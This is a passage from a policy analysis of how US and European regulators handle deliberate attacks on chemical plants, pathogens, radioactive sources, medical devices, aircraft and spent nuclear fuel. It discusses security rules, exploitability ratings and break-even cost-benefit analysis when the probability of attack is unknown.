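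The EPA proposed another reversal in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026). Companies would no longer have to answer requests from the public, who would instead use an EPA website that has no map and is searchable only by county or facility name. Some refineries and chemical plants would also no longer have to adopt safer technology where practicable. The EPA expects the changes to save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year, mostly from not having to install safer technology.

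The EPA proposes to drop the study of safer technology at existing plants, partly on the grounds that the safest choice may depend on whether the danger is equipment failure, a natural disaster, human error or malice. This is sometimes true. A plant that keeps less of a toxic chemical on site gives a saboteur less to release, but it may need more deliveries, and each truck can crash. But that is a reason to compare the dangers, and the EPA would require studies of safer technology only for new processes. According to its entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, the proposal "would not address the risks of non-accidental chemical releases".

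This split was reasonable while DHS dealt with attacks, but since CFATS lapsed, neither programme has required high-risk plants to protect themselves against attacks. As of August 2026, the EPA had not finalised its proposal, and the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Unless the agency acts first, companies must comply with most of the 2024 requirements by 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

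### Germany's single rule for accidents and intruders

Germany covers both dangers in one rule, the Hazardous Incident Ordinance. Like the American programmes, it applies to sites with more than a set quantity of listed substances, as *Neufassung StoerfallV* from the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) shows. Section 3, reproduced in the agency's *12. BImSchV*, requires operators to take the precautions needed to prevent major incidents. They must consider hazards inside the plant, hazards around it such as earthquakes and floods, and interference by unauthorised persons. They may leave one of these out only if it can reasonably be excluded as a cause of such an incident.

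Under this wording, an operator who wants to ignore an attack has to justify doing so, and can't set sabotage aside just because nobody can calculate its probability. The ordinance doesn't say how improbable an attack must be before an operator can reasonably exclude it, and opinions on that have changed. A research report for the Umweltbundesamt says that the duty was rather vague until September 11, which made it clear that politically motivated attacks on German plants could no longer readily be excluded. A government commission published guidance on intruders in October 2002.

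Practice became stricter without a change in the wording, which now covers computers too. Bezirksregierung Köln's *Fragenkatalog „Eingriffe Unbefugter“* (2023), a list of questions for operators from the regional authority in Cologne, asks who is responsible for access to server rooms and suggests locks for computer ports. A duty this general depends heavily on the inspectors who enforce it. But it does not expire, and an operator who is already studying how a tank might burst can consider sabotage at the same time.

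### Why Asilomar left out weapons

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. Many scientists had paused some of these experiments because they feared an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned this principle into guidelines the following year.

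The organisers knew that somebody might use the technique to make weapons but deliberately kept the subject off the agenda. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led them, later explained that they had three days to settle an urgent safety question. They expected others to deal with the remaining issues once these became imminent and could be estimated. A treaty banning biological weapons was also about to come into force.

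Limiting the agenda probably helped the scientists to agree, but the reasoning was flawed, because they could not estimate the chance of an accidental escape well in 1975 either, and they took precautions anyway. The treaty was less reassuring than it seemed, because the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Some of the Asilomar precautions were also useless against misuse. One was to work with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, but a person who wanted to cause an epidemic would choose a different strain.

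### Rules for dangerous pathogens

In 1995 American law let almost anyone own dangerous germs. That year Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a private collection that supplied laboratories. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because possessing plague was not itself a crime. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer. From 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them. But a laboratory that simply kept a select agent it already had did not have to tell anyone.

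Congress closed that gap after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people. It barred certain people, including those convicted of serious crimes, from handling select agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory holding these agents to register and everyone with access to them to pass an FBI check.

The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. The National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the new registration rules would not have stopped the attack, because Ivins worked at a government laboratory and had permission to handle anthrax. In 2012 the government created a top tier of select agents, and people who work with them must undergo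 continuing reliability checks. These checks guard against insiders better than registration does, though they still depend on colleagues noticing and reporting warning signs.

### A study of attacks without probabilities

A list of existing germs leaves open which new ones scientists should be allowed to make. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the experiments' risks and benefits, and the firm delivered its final report in 2016.

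For accidents, Gryphon modelled how a virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. Data on human error in laboratories were so poor that the report mostly compared altered viruses with ordinary strains rather than relying on absolute probabilities. It had even less data on deliberate acts. Its analysts reviewed past thefts and attacks to judge which acts were plausible, and estimated the harm if one succeeded. They then asked how often such an act would have to succeed to pose as great a risk as accidents. For example, with invented figures, if accidents cause an average of 10 deaths a year and a successful theft would cause 2,000, the two risks are equal when one theft succeeds every 200 years.

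This was more informative than leaving sabotage out of the totals, as Rasmussen's team did in 1975. The method can't show whether one successful theft in so many years is believable, but readers of the Gryphon report can judge that for themselves. The method also needs a reliable estimate of the harm, which is very uncertain for a virus that nobody has made. Gryphon described but did not quantify the danger that published results might teach someone how to make a worse virus, which physical security at the lab would not prevent.

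### Screening orders for DNA

Companies sell custom-made DNA to laboratories by mail. This weakens the select-agent rules, which assume that a person must get a dangerous virus from someone who already has it. In 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from ordered DNA, and in 2006 *The Guardian* bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA to show how little the sellers checked.

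In October 2010, the health department published voluntary guidance asking companies to verify their customers' identities and compare each order with the genes of select agents. If an order matched, the company was to find out whether the customer had a legitimate use for it. Many of the large companies already did this under their own agreement. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can offer lower prices. A customer turned away by one company can also try another.

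In April 2024 the White House science office put pressure on the companies by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared that they screened orders. The framework did not cover private buyers, but federally funded laboratories are such important customers that most suppliers would have had good reason to comply. That year researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a test, carried out with the FBI's knowledge, in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The test showed that screening could fail, but it did not show that an ordinary criminal could have turned the fragments into a virus.

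The purchasing requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and to make it enforceable through the terms of research grants. The order still called for comprehensive, verifiable screening. But the deadline passed in August without a replacement, which left laboratories unsure what they had to do.

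Bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require screening by law. One, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write the rules and test whether companies follow them. Such a law would cover private buyers and stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. It could not bind foreign suppliers that don't sell to Americans. Until Congress passes one, American companies screen because they choose to or because their customers require it.

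### Which harms from a dirty bomb count?

Hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. A thief could use one in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The NRC sorts sources into categories by how much radioactivity they contain, and requires the strictest security for the top two. It bases the category limits mainly on whether the radiation could kill or severely injure people within a short time.

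In 2019 the GAO argued that this test measured the wrong harm. The radiation from a dirty bomb would probably kill few people or none, but a hurried evacuation could cause many deaths, and cleaning up and abandoning buildings could be very expensive. Experts the GAO consulted agreed that these would be the main consequences. The GAO recommended that the NRC take them into account and tighten security for some smaller sources. The NRC disagreed, saying that its existing rules protected the public adequately.

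The GAO has the better argument about what to count, since an attacker may want the disruption that contamination causes. The NRC's main job is to protect people from radiation, and the economic damage would depend partly on how governments and the public reacted. If fear alone counted as harm, it would also be hard to say which sources were too small to matter. But contamination is a physical effect, and the authorities would have to move people out of a badly contaminated district however calm everyone was. A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of the scale. Scavengers broke open a source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died, but the authorities had to check more than 100,000 people for contamination and demolish several houses. Counting such disruption still doesn't settle how much security each smaller source needs.

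The dispute also affects who can buy a radioactive source. In 2022 the GAO reported that its investigators had used fake companies and forged licences to order sources from the third category, and that two suppliers had shipped them. Several small sources together can contain as much radioactivity as one in a more strictly regulated category, so a limit on each source does not limit how much a buyer can collect over several purchases.

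### How far the rules depend on lists and past events

Every binding rule described here uses a list or a threshold quantity to decide whom it covers, but the rules differ more in what they require. CFATS and the select-agent rules require checks on people as well as materials, and the German ordinance requires operators to consider what an intruder might do. DNA screening has begun to move away from lists of species. In 2023 the health department widened its guidance to cover any sequence known to help an organism cause disease or make a toxin, whether or not the organism is a select agent. This makes it harder for an attacker to evade screening by choosing an unlisted organism, but gives companies more doubtful cases to judge.

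Regulators acted after the anthrax letters and September 11, but they have not always waited for an attack. Harris had not attacked anyone when Congress passed the 1996 law, and the first DNA guidance followed demonstrations by scientists and journalists. The EPA's programme was a response to accidents, above all the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The scientists at Asilomar acted before any known accident with recombinant DNA, against a danger whose probability they could not calculate.

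## Can a safety rule work without estimating how likely an attack is?

Regulators can list dangerous chemicals and germs, but not software flaws that nobody has found yet. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft, which both depend on software, normally want engineers to estimate how often something will fail. For hacking, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead tells manufacturers to rate how easily an attack could succeed, not how likely it is. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also dropped its usual numerical standard for hacking, but it still considers likelihood to some extent.

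### Why the FDA rates exploitability

Medical device makers usually assess safety under ISO 14971, an international standard that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends a separate assessment for security. The agency says that cybersecurity failures can be intentional or unintentional, and that nobody can quantify the likelihood of an incident from "historical data or modeling". It advises manufacturers to rate exploitability instead, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness, without estimating how often anyone will try.

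The FDA's 2016 guidance on medical devices already in use suggests a common scoring system for rating how easily an attack could be carried out. The score depends on factors such as whether the attacker must touch the device or can reach it over a network, how complicated the attack is, and whether it works only if a user makes a mistake. The manufacturer then considers the score together with how badly a patient could be hurt.

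An example in the FDA guidance shows why the two assessments can differ. A nurse accidentally sets off an unknown, intermittent software bug. The manufacturer might reasonably accept that risk if the bug appears rarely enough in ordinary use. But an attacker could find out what triggers the bug and set it off continuously.

An attacker can also hit many devices at once. If all the bedside monitors on a hospital network restarted together, there might not be enough staff to watch every patient. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to describe separately how their devices would withstand an attack that could harm several patients.

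### What section 524B requires

Unlike the guidance, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, is binding. It covers any new device that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that "could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats". A device can fall under the law even if nobody has a reason to attack it. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB port counts even if only repair staff use it.

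A manufacturer applying to sell such a device must

- submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the device goes on sale, including how it will disclose them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- release updates on a regular schedule for known unacceptable weaknesses, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
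- list all the software components in the device, including those from other companies.

The law took effect on 29 March 2023. From 1 October that year, the FDA included it in the checklist it uses to refuse incomplete applications, according to *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023). The law does not apply to older devices unless the manufacturer submits a new application, for example to change the device.

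The FDA can also reject a device over a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. Its guidance gives the hypothetical example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer's further data were inadequate, the agency would probably refuse to clear the product.

### An insulin pump, from threat model to residual risk

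Suppose a company has designed an insulin pump that takes instructions by radio from a handheld controller but doesn't check who sent them. The company would begin with a threat model, a description of the whole system and how someone could interfere with it. The system includes the pump, the controller, the server that sends software updates, and any clinic computers that connect to them. The FDA recommends pessimistic assumptions, such as that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter messages on it. Here the company assumes that a stranger nearby can send radio signals to the pump.

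Next the company assesses the risk. An overdose of insulin can kill, so the severity is high. Exploitability is high if a person with cheap equipment could send the signal from across a room. It would be lower if the attack required a stolen controller and weeks of expert work. Before a device goes on sale, the company can either assume the worst case and protect against it, or justify a lower rating that will hold for the device's lifetime. The flaw is both dangerous and easy to exploit, so the company has to address it.

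The company redesigns the pump to accept only encrypted instructions from the patient's own controller, and to wait for the patient to press a button before giving an unusually large dose. Testers who did not work on the design then try to make the pump accept a false instruction. The company reports who they were, how long they had, what methods they used and what they found.

The residual risk is the danger that remains. Someone who stole the controller and could reach the pump might still cause an overdose. The company could program a maximum dose, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and tell patients what to do if they lose a controller. It should leave patients to manage a risk only if they are able to.

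The company never estimates how many people want to kill someone through an insulin pump. Such an estimate would have helped little in 2019, when the FDA warned that someone nearby could change the settings of certain older Medtronic pumps by radio. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed in this way, so an estimate based on past attacks would have put the risk at zero. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with a software update and recalled them.

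### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA requires any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about once per billion flight hours or less. The number comes from a rough calculation. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

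An engineer can meet this standard with independent backups, as with a reactor's cooling pumps. But a hacker who finds a flaw in one flight computer can use it against an identical backup, and against every other aircraft with the same software. Flying more hours without an attack doesn't make the flaw harder to use. Even for software mistakes that involve no hacker, aviation regulators require stricter development and testing for more critical software, rather than asking for a failure rate.

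There is also no useful record of attacks to count. There have been no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, an aircraft's flight electronics, according to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026). Reported incidents across the wider aviation industry fell from 562 in 2022 to 151 in 2024, then rose to 352 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*, but those figures do not represent break-ins to flight systems.

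The FAA therefore treats hacking separately, under the name "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". The term covers gaining access to an aircraft's information or electronic systems without permission, including through malware. It excludes physical attacks such as cutting wires, which other federal agencies handle, and electromagnetic jamming.

Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has dealt with this danger through special conditions, which are rules for a single aircraft design whose features existing standards don't cover. These generally require the manufacturer to keep intruders out of the aircraft's systems, prevent malicious changes to the equipment needed for safe flight, and give airlines procedures for maintaining the protection. FAA engineers review the design, and the manufacturer tests the protections on a prototype under an FAA-approved plan.

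The FAA issued 68 such conditions for cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022. Its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed replacing most of them with a standard rule for airliners, their engines and their propellers. Manufacturers would have to identify and assess the security risks from all such interactions and reduce them "as necessary for safety". The rule would closely follow the one Europe's aviation regulator adopted in 2020. The FAA expected to save only about $92,000 a year, because the substance of the requirements would stay the same.

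The proposal keeps some role for likelihood. Under its explanatory text, manufacturers would also need to analyse weaknesses for "the likelihood of exploitation", but the text sets no numerical limit and doesn't explain how to estimate that likelihood. A manufacturer could take the phrase to mean how easy an attack would be, as the FDA does, or how likely someone is to try one.

More than two years later, the rule is still not in force. By June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final version for White House review (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), and it does not appear to have published one by early December. It continues to write special conditions instead, including one on 1 June for a Boeing 757 that Honeywell had modified (Federal Register, 2026). The delay leaves no obvious gap in protection for new designs, because the special conditions impose much the same duties.

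The attacks the rule excludes are a greater concern. Leaving jamming out of a rule about hacking is reasonable only if someone deals with it elsewhere. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) reported that the FAA had identified jamming and false radio signals as threats to aviation but had not finished assessing the risks.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" attacks on machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, extends a similar duty to products such as industrial robots and power presses. Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, their control systems must withstand third parties' "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The directive that the regulation replaces had no such requirement. A manufacturer that fits a press with a guard to protect workers' hands, for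 example, will also have to consider whether an outsider could switch off the guard's sensor through the factory network.

The regulation gives no probability below which an attack stops being foreseeable. One manufacturer might argue that nobody would bother to attack its presses, while another might consider any known method of attack foreseeable. The FDA guidance says medical device manufacturers should treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as reasonably foreseeable, so they can't dismiss a known weakness just because nobody has used it against their product. The same approach would also suit machinery, because an inspector can more easily check whether a weakness is known than whether anyone has a motive to use it.

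### What the ratings leave out

Exploitability corresponds roughly to vulnerability in the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. The FDA keeps vulnerability and consequence but drops threat, the probability that someone attacks, so manufacturers in effect assume that someone will try.

Leaving out the likelihood of an attack removes the number that experts were least able to supply, and outsiders can check the ratings that remain. If a company says that nobody can send its pump a false instruction, testers can check by trying to send one, but they can't check a claim that one pump in 100,000 will be attacked.

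However, a failed break-in proves less than a successful one, because other attackers may have more time or skill. The FDA therefore wants to know how long the testers worked and how independent they were, and it recommends repeating the tests, for example every year. It also warns that a weakness will probably become easier to exploit as a device ages. So a rating that is correct when a device goes on sale can be wrong five years later.

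Leaving the threat out of the ratings also discards useful information. Two flaws in a heart monitor might be equally dangerous and equally easy to exploit, but one might let a criminal demand a ransom while the other offers an attacker no benefit. A company that can fix only one this month should start with the first, yet both would get the same rating. The FDA partly makes up for this, without forecasting attacks, by telling manufacturers to design out any weakness listed in a government catalogue of those that attackers are already using.

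The more serious objection is that manufacturers may have to pay for protection against attacks that nobody wants to make. A murderer who can get close to someone with an insulin pump usually has simpler methods. The FDA answers that the security work should match the risk. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security measures, while one that helps control a patient's treatment needs more. Companies may also justify a rating below the worst case. The FAA limits its proposal to attacks that could affect an aircraft's safety, so it doesn't cover a flaw in the card reader that passengers use to pay unless the flaw gives access to a system that does affect safety.

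These limits reduce the cost, but they depend on how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, so a manufacturer would still have to fix a dangerous and easily exploited flaw that no attacker wants to exploit.

A better reply is that software can hurt people whom the attacker never meant to harm. The WannaCry malware of 2017 spread by itself and disabled hospital systems and medical devices in many countries. In 2020 a ransomware attack forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to send patients elsewhere, although the attackers had apparently meant to extort money from a university. Such unintended harm is a good reason to disregard motive for devices on a network, but a weaker one for a flaw that someone can exploit only by standing near a particular person.

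How much a regulator needs to know about the likelihood of an attack depends on the cost of the fix. In February 2026 the FAA ordered owners of certain Bombardier business jets to fit locks to network connections after faults were found in the existing ones, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Fitting a lock is a small job compared with redesigning an aircraft's network, so the FAA hardly needs to know how likely an attack is before requiring locks.

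Some fixes carry risks of their own. In 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, though it knew of no patient harmed by a hacker. From experience with earlier updates, the manufacturer estimated that about 3 in 100,000 updates would make the pacemaker stop working completely, or about 14 failures if every patient had the update. The FDA advised patients to discuss it with their doctors at their next regular visit. The doctors had no estimate of the risk of an attack to weigh against the risk of the update, and an exploitability rating could not provide one.

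## How can costs and benefits be weighed when the chance of attack is unknown?

Even without estimating the risk of an attack, the doctors discussing the pacemaker update could have worked out how likely an attack would have to be for the update to be worthwhile. If a hacked pacemaker does as much harm as a pacemaker that stops working because of the update, and the update removes the whole danger of hacking, the update is worthwhile when the chance of being hacked over the device's remaining life is above 3 in 100,000, the update's failure rate. Deciding whether a chance is above a given figure is easier than estimating the chance itself.

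Break-even analysis applies this reasoning to regulation by calculating how likely an attack must be for a protective rule to be worth its cost. Regulators use it because they can usually estimate what a rule will cost and, roughly, what an attack would destroy, but not how often attacks will happen.

### The formula

A rule's yearly benefit is the number of successful attacks expected each year without it, multiplied by the loss from each attack and by the share of the risk that the rule removes. The rule breaks even when that benefit equals its yearly cost, so

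break-even attack frequency = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed).

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and halves the risk of a successful attack, which would cause $10 billion in losses. The break-even frequency of successful attacks without the rule is $100 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.5) = 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. At that rate, the rule would prevent an average of one attack per century, saving $10 billion, which equals its cost over the same period.

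The result is a frequency of successful attacks without the rule in place. An official can't check it just by counting attacks since the rule took effect, because the rule may have prevented some.

The share of the risk removed is also uncertain, partly because attackers may switch to other targets. If half the attackers whom the rule stops do equal damage at an unprotected target, the rule removes only a quarter of the risk instead of half. It then breaks even only if, without it, attacks would happen at least once every 25 years on average.

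### Circular A-4

Most federal agencies must show the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) the costs and benefits of their major rules. OMB's guidance, Circular A-4 (first issued in 2003), advises an agency that can't put a number on an important benefit to work out how large that benefit would have to be to cover the rule's cost. OMB calls this a "threshold" or break-even analysis and treats it as one aid to a decision. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OMB's regulatory review office under President Barack Obama, would make it the deciding test in nearly all such cases.

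OMB revised Circular A-4 in 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew the revision and restored the 2003 text in a memorandum that the White House dates to 12 February 2025. The White House's list of memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no later change. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports updating the circular, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

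The choice of version matters for rules against rare attacks mainly because of discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present costs. The 2003 text sets rates of 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 text set 2%. At a higher rate, a rule that costs a lot now and protects for decades must prevent more attacks to break even.

### Passports at the land border

DHS faced the problem when it proposed that Americans returning by land from Canada or Mexico should show a passport, a cheaper passport card or a trusted-traveller card. Its border agency needed a cost-benefit analysis, and two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, supplied a method. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, turned the usual formula around. They took the expected yearly loss from all terrorism in the United States and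 calculated what share of it the rule would have to remove:

share needed = annual cost ÷ expected annual loss.

The agency's preferred version of the rule would cost about $360 million a year, counting the documents, the government's expenses and the value of trips that people would no longer make. The researchers estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, so the rule would have to reduce that loss by 7% to 13% to break even.

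The loss figure came from a commercial model that Risk Management Solutions built for insurers. The model covers thousands of possible attacks, and experts on terrorists' intentions and abilities supply the probabilities. Its expected yearly losses were about 450 deaths, more than 8,000 injuries (most of them minor) and $1.3 billion in property damage, according to *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007), the working paper behind the article.

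The analysis therefore still depended on the unknown probability, because the loss figure included it. If the experts had overstated the risk by a factor of two, the rule would have to reduce it by 14% to 26%. If they had understated it by as much, a reduction of 3.5% to 6.6% would be enough. Part of the range came from valuing a death at $3 million or $6 million, which is an ethical choice as well as an economic one.

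LaTourrette and Willis also tried the more common approach of asking how many attacks of one kind the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. The 740 nuclear explosions in the model caused an average loss of $42 billion. At an estimated cost of $425 million a year, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one such explosion every 100 years. The largest explosion caused a loss of $625 billion, and preventing one of that size every 1,400 years would be enough. So the rule could look hard or easy to justify, depending on which attack the analyst chose. They thought this approach suited rules aimed at one weapon or target better than it suited a border check, which affects many kinds of attack and may lead terrorists to switch between them.

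Neither calculation measures how much a passport check reduces terrorism. Removing 7% of the national risk is a lot to expect from such a check, since a terrorist may hold a genuine passport or already live in the country. No one had settled that question when the rule took effect in June 2009.

### The bill for homeland security

Two years later, Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied the frequency version of the formula to the whole increase in American security spending since September 11. They put the increase at $75 billion a year: $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from states and cities. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk of terrorism, and that the new spending had removed another 45%.

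| Loss from each attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | More than the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 would probably have caused | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | Upper estimate for the London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 in 30 years |

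Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in spending was excessive, because nothing in the record suggested attacks on the scale needed to justify it. The 45% reduction in risk is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Even if the new spending had removed all the risk, it would have had to prevent 750 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in losses, to break even.

Mueller and Stewart acknowledged that a total can hide good measures among bad ones. In separate work, they found that strengthening cockpit doors was worth the cost but putting air marshals on flights was not.

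Their reading of the record also casts doubt on the border study's loss figure. They put an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist at about 1 in 3.5 million a year, or roughly 90 deaths nationwide. The expected death toll in the insurers' model was five times as high. If the whole expected loss were a fifth of the model's figure, the passport rule would have to remove between 35% and 67% of all terrorism risk to justify its cost. But the model included catastrophes that have never happened, which a historical average leaves out.

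### Deterrence, extreme losses and indirect harm

An obvious objection to Mueller and Stewart is that attacks were rare because the spending worked. The formula depends on how many attacks would have succeeded without the spending, which nobody can observe. They answered that, by the usual standards of acceptable risk, the new measures would be justified only if they had prevented more than 3,000 deaths a year, equivalent to a September 11 every year. All the plots uncovered by the authorities in the United States since 2001 would have killed far fewer people, even if every one had succeeded.

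That answer leaves out people who were deterred before they began a plot. Al-Qaeda operatives rejected a nuclear plant near New York as a target partly because they thought its airspace was protected, and no count of foiled attacks would include that decision. But deterrence would have to be enormous to close the gap, and attacks were also rare before 2001, although the country spent much less then.

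Another reply is that averages miss the rare attack that does most of the damage. Allowing for attacks as deadly as September 11 still does not justify the spending. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, the spending would be justified only if one occurred in the United States roughly every 14 months. Clauset and Woodard's estimate, described earlier, of an 11% to 35% chance over 40 years works out at one somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years. Their most pessimistic forecast, which assumed five times as many terrorist attacks as in 2007, works out at about one every four years.

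Nuclear terrorism is harder to dismiss, since preventing one explosion in 30 years would justify all the spending. Mueller and Stewart replied that anyone who fears this should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection. This is a good argument about how to divide a budget, but in making it they concede that a large enough loss can justify spending to prevent an attack that has never happened.

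The losses may also be larger than the direct damage. The insurers' model left out most indirect harm, including lasting changes in how people spend and failures that spread from one system to another. Mueller and Stewart's estimate of $200 billion for September 11 did include indirect losses. They also considered an attack that provokes a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, and found that the spending would have to prevent roughly one such attack every 30 years to be justified. They advised against overreacting, but a regulator deciding whether to guard a chemical plant cannot control how a future president will respond, so it may have to count part of the cost of that response as a result of the attack.

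Security measures cause indirect harm too. Mueller and Stewart cited an estimate that airport delays cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead of fly. Their $75 billion figure omitted these deaths, along with private companies' spending and the time passengers lose in queues. Counting indirect effects fairly would raise the estimated cost of security as well as its benefit.

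### The spent-fuel calculation

For example, the NRC did a full cost-benefit calculation for its decision on spent fuel but left out attacks. Used reactor fuel must spend several years in a deep pool of water, which cools it and shields workers from radiation. Many American plants have packed their pools tightly because the country has no permanent place to put the fuel. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat, catch fire and spread radioactive caesium over a wide area. After about five years of cooling, operators can move fuel to dry casks like those at Diablo Canyon, which leaves less in the pool to burn.

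After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC considered making plants move their older fuel out of their pools sooner. In 2013 its staff studied a severe earthquake at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and estimated that such an earthquake would cause a release from the pool about once in 10 million years, or less often. They then analysed the costs and benefits for plants across the country.

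The staff multiplied the yearly chance of a fire by the harm that moving the fuel would avoid, and summed the results over the pool's remaining life. The harm included the cost of relocating people and cleaning up land, plus $2,000 for every person-rem (a dose of one rem to one person). The main calculation counted only harm within 50 miles. On that basis, a fire at an average site would cause about $125 billion in damage. Moving the older fuel would cut the radioactive release by about 99% and cost around $50 million per pool.

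The staff found that the benefit did not justify the cost, although it did in some calculations that used higher values for radiation doses and no 50-mile limit. In May 2014 the commissioners agreed to end the work, but the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, dissented.

The calculation covered earthquakes and other accidents but not sabotage, so it in effect counted attacks as zero, as the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had. The omission matters more here because the NRC used the total to decide whether to require a protection that would also work against attackers. A National Academies report published in 2006 had found that nobody could quantify the probability of a terrorist attack on spent fuel, but that a successful attack on a pool was difficult and still possible.

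In 2016 another National Academies committee, which Congress had asked to draw lessons from Fukushima, criticised the NRC for leaving sabotage out of its analysis and not properly considering the risks of dry casks. The committee recommended a new assessment of accidents and sabotage for both pools and casks, but did not conclude that plants should move the fuel.

Edwin Lyman and two other physicists, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel, went further in *Science* in 2017. They objected that the NRC had left out terrorism, used a 50-mile limit, and assumed that contaminated areas could be cleaned up within a year. Contamination from Chernobyl and Fukushima had lasted much longer than a year, and Chernobyl's had spread far beyond 50 miles. They estimated that a fire in a densely packed pool could, on average, force about 8 million people to move and cause $2 trillion in damage, 16 times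 the NRC's figure.

Break-even analysis shows how much these objections change the result. Suppose the $50 million buys 20 years of protection, or $2.5 million a year before discounting, and that cutting the release by 99% cuts the damage by as much. With the NRC's damage figure, the break-even frequency is

$2.5 million ÷ ($125 billion × 0.99) ≈ 0.00002 a year,

or one fire per pool every 50,000 years. With roughly 100 pools, that is one fire somewhere in the country every 500 years. With damage of $2 trillion, one fire every 8,000 years would be enough. Using the 7% discount rate from Circular A-4 nearly doubles the yearly cost, and therefore the frequency needed.

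A reader can accept the larger damage figure without holding any view about terrorists, since it applies equally to a fire started by an earthquake. The effect of omitting sabotage does depend on such a view. If accidents everywhere were as rare as estimated for Peach Bottom, they would fall far short of the break-even frequency based on the NRC's damage figure, and attacks would have to make up nearly all of the difference. Informed people could disagree about whether terrorists would succeed in starting a pool fire once in 500 years, but the NRC did not consider that question in its calculation.

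The NRC argues that its security rules deal with sabotage. After September 11, it required stronger guard forces and ordered plants to prepare ways of adding or spraying water in an emergency and to arrange the fuel to keep the hottest pieces apart. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, since a few plants still fail mock attacks each year and a real attacker may exceed the design basis threat. The NRC should have included the effect on the remaining risk when it estimated the benefit of moving the fuel.

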